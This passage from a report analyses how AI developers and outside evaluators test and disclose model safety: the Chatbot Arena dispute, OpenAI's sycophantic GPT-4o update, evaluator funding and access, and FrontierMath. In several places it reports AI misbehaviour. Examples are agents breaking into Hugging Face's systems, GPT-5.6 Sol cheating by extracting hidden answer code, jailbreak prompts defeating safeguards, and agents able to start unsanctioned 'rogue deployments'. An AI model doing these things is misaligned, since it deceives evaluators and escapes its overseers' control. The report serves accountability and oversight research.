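Developers' own staff also miss flaws. Charnock and colleagues mention that a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, recently spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in the UK and the US, working with unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, found prompts that defeated them in a wide range of cases, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. In both cases the developers had given the outsiders unusual access.

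### What to test, and how hard to try

Williams and Scurrell (2026) claim in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready, rather than to find as many failures as possible. They infer this from the companies' commercial incentives and don't measure it. They also give an explanation that requires no bad motive, which is that red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. A security engineer could have tested that assistant for weeks and missed this failure because they didn't think to talk to it like a bored child.

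The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports seven experts' grades for nine companies, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. None of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed. These trials compare how well people do at a harmful task with and without the model's help. The reviewers also found no results from xAI on whether its model could do AI research, and none from Meta on manipulation. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so a company that hasn't run one is not necessarily avoiding the answer, but it can truthfully say it has no trial evidence that its chatbot helps people make weapons.

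The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose the short-story trick gets the gas instructions out of a chatbot once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it work at least once, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. If neither sees it work, both can write "we found no failures" in the system card, and a reader can't tell the two results apart unless the card gives the number of attempts.

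Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task on its first try may succeed with better software tools or on its twentieth try. Staff have every reason to keep trying when they test mathematics, because a high score helps to sell the model, but they have a reason to stop early when they test hacking, because a high score may delay the release. The quality of elicitation evidently differs between companies, since reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's and called xAI's weak.

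### Which version to test: the Chatbot Arena dispute

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model, each slightly better than the others at something. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, that score will overstate the model's ability.

The best-documented dispute over how developers test their own models and report the results concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores that, like chess ratings, account for the strength of each model's opponents. The scores measure which answers visitors prefer, not how safe the models are.

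In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) searched a sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025 for models that developers were testing privately. They counted 27 versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could see all its versions' scores, while the public saw only the released version's score.

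A score is partly luck because it depends on which visitors vote, and the highest of many scores usually reflects more good luck than most. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

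The site's operator, Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. This is correct, since with margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the objection that a developer can take advantage of the error. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with the same margins, the best would on average score about 22 points above its true level.

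The size of the advantage in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but in one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ in quality, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new visitors voted on the released model.

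Arena is probably right that an advantage gained by luck fades, but a version that really does suit the site's visitors keeps its advantage. Arena considers this good, since a benchmark ought to help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on how well visitors' tastes match customers' needs. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so its results are weak evidence of how people would vote.

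They also disagreed about fairness. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and big laboratories submitted more because they made more. The researchers acknowledge that most of them worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena said Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It promised to state the policy more clearly and, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

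The promise did not include publishing the scores of the rejected versions. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the operator's first reply did not address this, because outsiders could use those scores to judge how well a company was doing at building useful models. Outsiders could also see how much the published score depended on selection. The same selection can happen inside a company, where nobody tracks how many versions were tested. A developer might run its refusal tests on ten candidates, release the one with the best result and report that result accurately. Customers would still find the model somewhat worse than its card suggests.

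### Pass marks, and who can stop a release

A bad result can delay a launch only if it falls short of a standard and somebody has the power to act on it. Developers set these standards in their safety frameworks, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the thresholds are rarely numerical. Suppose a framework calls for action if a model gives "significant help" to a novice making a weapon. Staff who are about to launch a model may sincerely judge that the help in a borderline case is not significant. If the framework said "raises the success rate by ten percentage points", they would have to accept the result or change the threshold, and outsiders could notice the change.

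The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause when a model came near a dangerous threshold. Anthropic, for instance, had promised to pause alone if necessary, but replaced this with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. There is a real argument for this condition, because a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but if every company reasons this way, none will pause.

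Someone at each developer also has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can override it. The reviewers could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. They noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and that xAI's does not specify who decides. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and its framework was the most detailed of those reviewed. An executive who answers for both safety and revenue has a reason to find the reassuring evidence more convincing, though none of this proves that an executive has released a model against good advice.

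### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of one failed release shows how these choices combine. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

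OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers in several ways and adjusting the models to produce more of the high-scoring kind. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

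Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on sets of prepared questions and conversations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experts who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly called the problem sycophancy.

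OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update that had measured well but made a few people uneasy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this flaw. It measured thumbs-up clicks and other signs of approval, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer trial might have shown users growing tired of the flattery or coming to depend on it.

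The tests used to approve releases missed the flaw because none of them measured sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. In this report's terms, the flaw was somewhere between undiscovered and undisclosed, because some people had noticed it but could not say what it was.

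The managers' decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that strange behaviour is common in models under development, that a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release, and that relying on someone's impression feels risky. Testers probably say a model feels off before many launches that turn out well. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone suppressed a report, though it is the company's own version of events.

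The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an approximate measure or a tester's judgement. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other measurements and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

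OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI makes those announcements, but they can't see how much weight it gives testers' doubts when deciding whether to launch.

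### What the published reports contain

At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described its safety tests in system cards only for what it called "big new launches", which let it decide which launches were big. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that the model was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its card in August. By the time a late card appears, even if it is accurate, many customers have already chosen the model and most reviewers have finished reviewing it.

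The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

Part of this fall comes from stricter criteria. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also warns about the new criteria, despite its title. Better evidence of declining transparency comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the three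 highest scorers.

Companies tend to publish the results of their risk tests, but seldom with enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data. Similarly, a model trained on a well-known list of dangerous requests may refuse everything on the list in a safety test and still answer a new dangerous request.

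The scores fit the idea that what a company loses by withholding information depends on its buyers. IBM scored 95, and the three companies at the top all sell mainly to businesses, which are more likely than individual users to ask for documents before they buy. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. Companies that prepared their own reports and corresponded with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to do that work.

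The experts working for the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and no other company higher than a D+. The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and two of the ten indicators behind these grades are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with that policy, however much it disclosed about its models. The institute also says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

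### Models at work before their release

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model to the public, but their own staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that do sensitive work inside a developer, such as writing the code that trains the next model, generating its training data or evaluating other models. A flaw in a model used this way could affect its successors before any customer has seen the model.

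A company has a strong reason to start using a good model early. Anthropic reported that its staff used its Mythos model widely late in its development, and that the preview version made them four times as productive on average. A company that waited for every test to finish would go without that benefit for weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so OpenAI drew criticism for being candid about a practice that may be common.

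Rules have begun to cover developers' internal use of their models. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice calls for them to describe how they have used a model. But Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments or what they should make public, and that there is no standard procedure for public reporting. They propose that developers report, among other things, how long models work without human supervision and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

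Charnock and colleagues consider the developers' objections in some detail. A company that reports how much computing power it devotes to internal models might reveal its research plans, and its competitors might speed up in response. Running difficult tests every few months is also a burden. They think summaries, delays and confidential reports would deal with most of these problems. These measures don't address embarrassment, though. A company that lets models work for days with little supervision may attract regulators' attention if it says so, and a confidential report to the regulator wouldn't prevent that. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer is better off finding out about a dangerous practice before it causes an accident. That is true, but the company could correct the practice without telling anybody.

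### What employees may say

When a developer tests in private, its employees may be the only people who know what the system card leaves out. Two kinds of agreement can keep them quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's secrets, which has an obvious legitimate purpose, since a departing engineer could take valuable methods to a competitor. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company even if they reveal no secret, and it mostly protects the company's reputation.

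Both reduce the chance that outsiders learn of a hidden flaw. In the worked example from the previous section, a firm hid more of its bad results when exposure was less likely. An agreement that silences former staff could therefore lead a company to withhold results it would otherwise have published, even if the company adopted the agreement for another reason.

In the best-known case, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For some, that equity was most of what they owned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. The company then removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless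 the obligation was mutual. No public evidence showed that the agreements had concealed any particular flaw in a model, though they made it harder for the people who had signed them to provide such evidence.

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies by mid-2026. Meta and Google DeepMind had described parts of theirs in other ways. The better policies offered anonymous channels and covered AI-specific concerns, such as a breach of the safety framework or a misleading statement to a regulator. They contained much less detail about how the company would investigate a report, and even the best companies scored close to zero on this.

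Employees also learn less from a policy than from their colleagues' experience. Reviewers rated Meta's policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and they cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. They had no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that employees there had nothing to report or that they were afraid to report it. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures whatever an employee has signed, but someone who is unsure whether the law applies may decide not to report a problem.

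### The comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own product. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing modified its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The 737 MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only in rare conditions. During development, the company gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

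The US Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for certifying the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the process.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting into the normalisation of deviance, a concept from research on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually comes to seem normal, even if nobody is dishonest. Four things encourage the drift: pressure to deliver, confidence based on past success, internal divisions that keep information from the people who could act on it, and regulators who grow too close to the industry.

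The GPT-4o release supports two of these. OpenAI asked whether its testers' vague doubts justified withholding the update, which put the burden of proof on the people urging caution, as NASA had done before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI also had not built its research on emotional reliance into the tests it used to approve releases. But it withdrew the update within days, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying for the more than four months between its two crashes. The comparison therefore fits AI flaws that take months to appear, or that appear only inside the company, better than flaws that users notice within days.

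The pledges to pause did weaken over time, as a claim about drift requires, but they don't fit the theory very well. The companies rewrote published documents, in some cases adding explicit conditions about their competitors. That looks more like deliberate calculation, which Barkett and colleagues contrast with the normalisation of deviance, than like a standard slipping unnoticed.

In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Given that admission, the 737 MAX case was not purely one of good people drifting into disaster either. Nobody has shown that AI developers have deceived a regulator in the same way about a test result.

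The choice of cases is another weakness. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that three disasters can't show how often such drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including healthcare and railways. If nearly all organisations that manage danger under commercial pressure behave like this, we can't conclude from the same behaviour at an AI company that the company is close to a catastrophe.

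The comparison with aviation is strongest on self-certification. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. In most cases, no regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a model before its release. Williams and Scurrell cite aviation as an industry that rejects self-certification and requires independent approval. The 737 MAX had that approval, but Boeing's own employees did much of the analysis behind it.

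## Who pays outside evaluators, grants them access and approves what they publish

Outside evaluators have no model to sell, so their findings should be easier to trust than a developer's own. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports on the launch of AVERI, which campaigns for outside evaluations. Its founder, Miles Brundage, once worked on policy at OpenAI and thinks AI companies should not audit their own models.

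An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access, because only the developer can let anyone test a model before its release. Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, although an Illinois law will require audits of the largest developers from 2028. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "you have to stay on their good side." The developer often also chooses the evaluator, decides how long it can use the model and reads the report before anyone else does.

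### Choosing and paying the evaluator

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence what the evaluator examines. For example, a developer that expected bad results on dangerous chemistry could hire an excellent evaluator and ask it to test only for hacking.

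In July 2026 OpenAI agreed the scope of an investigation with three outside researchers, after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' messages from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. OpenAI discussed training in its own report on the same day and said that training had reinforced some of the model's cheating, but outsiders had no independent account of the training to compare with OpenAI's.

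Cost can also limit what outside evaluators examine. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it tested whether someone could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the tests, which were expensive to run. Reviewers can point out a badly designed test, but they are less likely to discover a failure that only a different test would reveal.

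Evaluators disagree about whether to charge. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, generally asks its clients for a fair market price. It promises in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) never to accept pay that depends on the outcome, and to take no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also charges developers, to avoid subsidising private companies, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*.

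Apollo's rule prevents a client from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the client can still hire another evaluator next time. Suppose a client has a 90% chance each year of renewing its contract with an evaluator that writes gentle reports, and a 60% chance with one that writes harsh reports. The gentle evaluator can expect an average of ten years of work, including the first, and the harsh one two and a half.

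Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list other financial ties. An evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer that used to employ them, or hope to work there later. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie cite the cautionary example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

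Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding, and good tests are becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking test would require him to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

### Access and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. Developers often give evaluators only black-box access, which can make a model look less capable than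 it is. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, for example, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could leak a company's methods or unintentionally pass them to a competitor. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March 2026. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model with METR would still want to know about the theft.

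Evaluators need enough use of a model as well as the right kind of access. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator limited to 10 million tokens could have followed the same procedure honestly and concluded that the model was less dangerous.

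OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such results as a lower bound. It also asks those testing its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. This gives OpenAI some influence over the method, but it probably makes the tests more rigorous, because a model can do more with good tools. Evaluators can also add their own set-ups.

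Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues note, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. An evaluator making 150 attempts a day would need twenty days to make the 3,000 attempts that give it a 95% chance of seeing the short-story trick work. In five days, its chance would be 53%. Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so a developer might refuse the extra weeks even if it has no idea what the evaluator would find.

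### Confidentiality and approval

Developers would not share secrets with an evaluator that didn't keep them. Within METR, staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also tells them not to comment on developers based on non-public information, except in official communications. A researcher who learned through confidential work that a company's safeguards were weak therefore could not say so in an interview.

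Evaluators may also need the developer's approval for what they publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

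The summary that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust.

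METR sometimes removes material from the reports it publishes. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what it had redacted from its earlier report on GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions. He may well be right, but readers can't check this without the redacted text.

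Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for an evaluator publishing a conclusion based on private facts without revealing those facts. He doesn't mean this as an insult. The practice lets the public benefit from evidence that a company would never publish, provided that people trust the evaluator's judgement.

### The terms of five evaluators

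Readers have rarely been able to find out the terms evaluators worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside bodies published between 2023 and early 2025. Only three gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline for comparison. Seven specified the evaluators' access, computing power or time.

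The table compares five evaluators, including Irregular, a commercial company that sells security testing to AI developers.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly donors; no money from AI companies, but free use of their models | For GPT-5.6 Sol, two versions of the model and its raw reasoning | OpenAI could block some conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol |
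| Apollo Research | Usually the company it works for, at a market price | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5; raw reasoning from OpenAI's models since GPT-5 | Its published norms do not cover this |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave no contract terms |
| Irregular | Its clients, including AI developers | Varies with the contract | Varies with the contract; the public rarely sees such terms |
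| AVERI | No fee for its test of Google's Gemini; no cash from frontier companies or their executives, but free use of models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without seeing inside it | AVERI gave Google a confidential report; the public got no safety score |

METR has become stricter about whose donations it accepts. Beth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. It can do without developers' fees, but it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models.

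METR's evaluation work depends largely on developers' permission. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The three produced without any company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

AVERI also refuses cash but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When someone asked whether Google had paid for the Gemini test, Brundage defended the policy and said evaluators should have an explicit policy on payment so that they don't drift towards taking developers' money and adopting weak standards. Free use also creates some dependence, because testing a large model thoroughly would otherwise be expensive, but AVERI's staff don't rely on it for their salaries.

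### METR's industry report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication. This is an improvement on the later GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement, which covered only one company's model. But the four companies still had considerable control over the report's contents. Each decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could withdraw silently at any point before deciding. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

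Letting companies withdraw silently has the same effect as the presence of untested firms in the economists' models, because readers can't tell whether a missing company had bad results. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results looked bad, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to think worse of the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers would not have been told if it had.

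METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the report. It tried not to invite comparisons between them and had a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, its mistakes would tend to favour the companies.

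The main finding was still uncomfortable for the companies. METR concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not have made these deployments hard to shut down.

### Evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings

AI evaluation is too new to show how much evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate biases results, but researchers have measured this kind of bias in older markets. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others,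 the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to remeasure a random sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the remeasurements did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Factories audited under the new system also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

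The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and remeasurement together, so the overall result does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Credit-rating agencies offer a test of whether payment alone affects an evaluator's judgments. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. It raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality.

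The 2008 financial crisis is a more famous example but weaker evidence. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Issuers had paid for those ratings, but poor models and the collapse in house prices also contributed to the downgrades.

Both studies are most relevant to evaluators that charge developers. Based on the bond study, we would expect their reports to be most lenient where the fees are largest and the results are worst. The bond study applies to METR and AVERI only if access influences evaluators as a fee does, and METR's admissions about its industry report suggest that it partly does.

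Gujarat's reforms would be hard to copy in full. The researchers could assign auditors at random because many audit firms measured the same pollutants with standard equipment. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon, and they use different methods. Gujarat's factories also had a reason to respond to an honest audit, because the regulator could close them. Remeasurement would be easier to copy, because a second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests. But while two engineers measuring the same chimney should roughly agree, a second team testing a model might get different results because it wrote better prompts.

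### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that would take experts hours or days to solve. At the time, the best models could solve about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed in a revised paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

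A user of the forum LessWrong complained in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark knew nothing about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

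Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's original score might have been higher because OpenAI used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems, any of which could explain the gap without cheating. But people had reason to suspect the original score because OpenAI had the solutions and Epoch AI had kept quiet about it. They would not have had that reason if an unconnected body had set the problems.

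Epoch AI responded by preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It also now discloses more about its funding. It states that it created FrontierMath in partnership with OpenAI and has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, although most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It also lists donations of $70,000 or more, including one of $70,000 towards the benchmark in March 2025. Mathematicians can now find out before writing a problem that the company whose models Epoch AI measures may also be its customer.

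### Pooled funds and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what the largest US companies pay their financial auditors. Evaluators would rotate between companies, and a protected channel would let people report interference.

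If AI companies paid evaluators through a pooled fund, evaluators would not have to worry about whether a critical report would lose them a contract, because no single company could end their work. The companies could still reduce their contributions together if they found the reports too harsh, unless a law fixed the amount. The fund also couldn't make a company hand over a model for testing. Brundage has suggested pooled funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

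Rotation and random assignment leave less time for useful testing, because each new evaluator has to learn how the company works. If an evaluator has four weeks and needs two of them to do this, a company that gets a new evaluator every time will get only two weeks of useful testing each time. Each new evaluator is also another organisation that knows the company's secrets and could leak them.

### Audit cards and assurance levels

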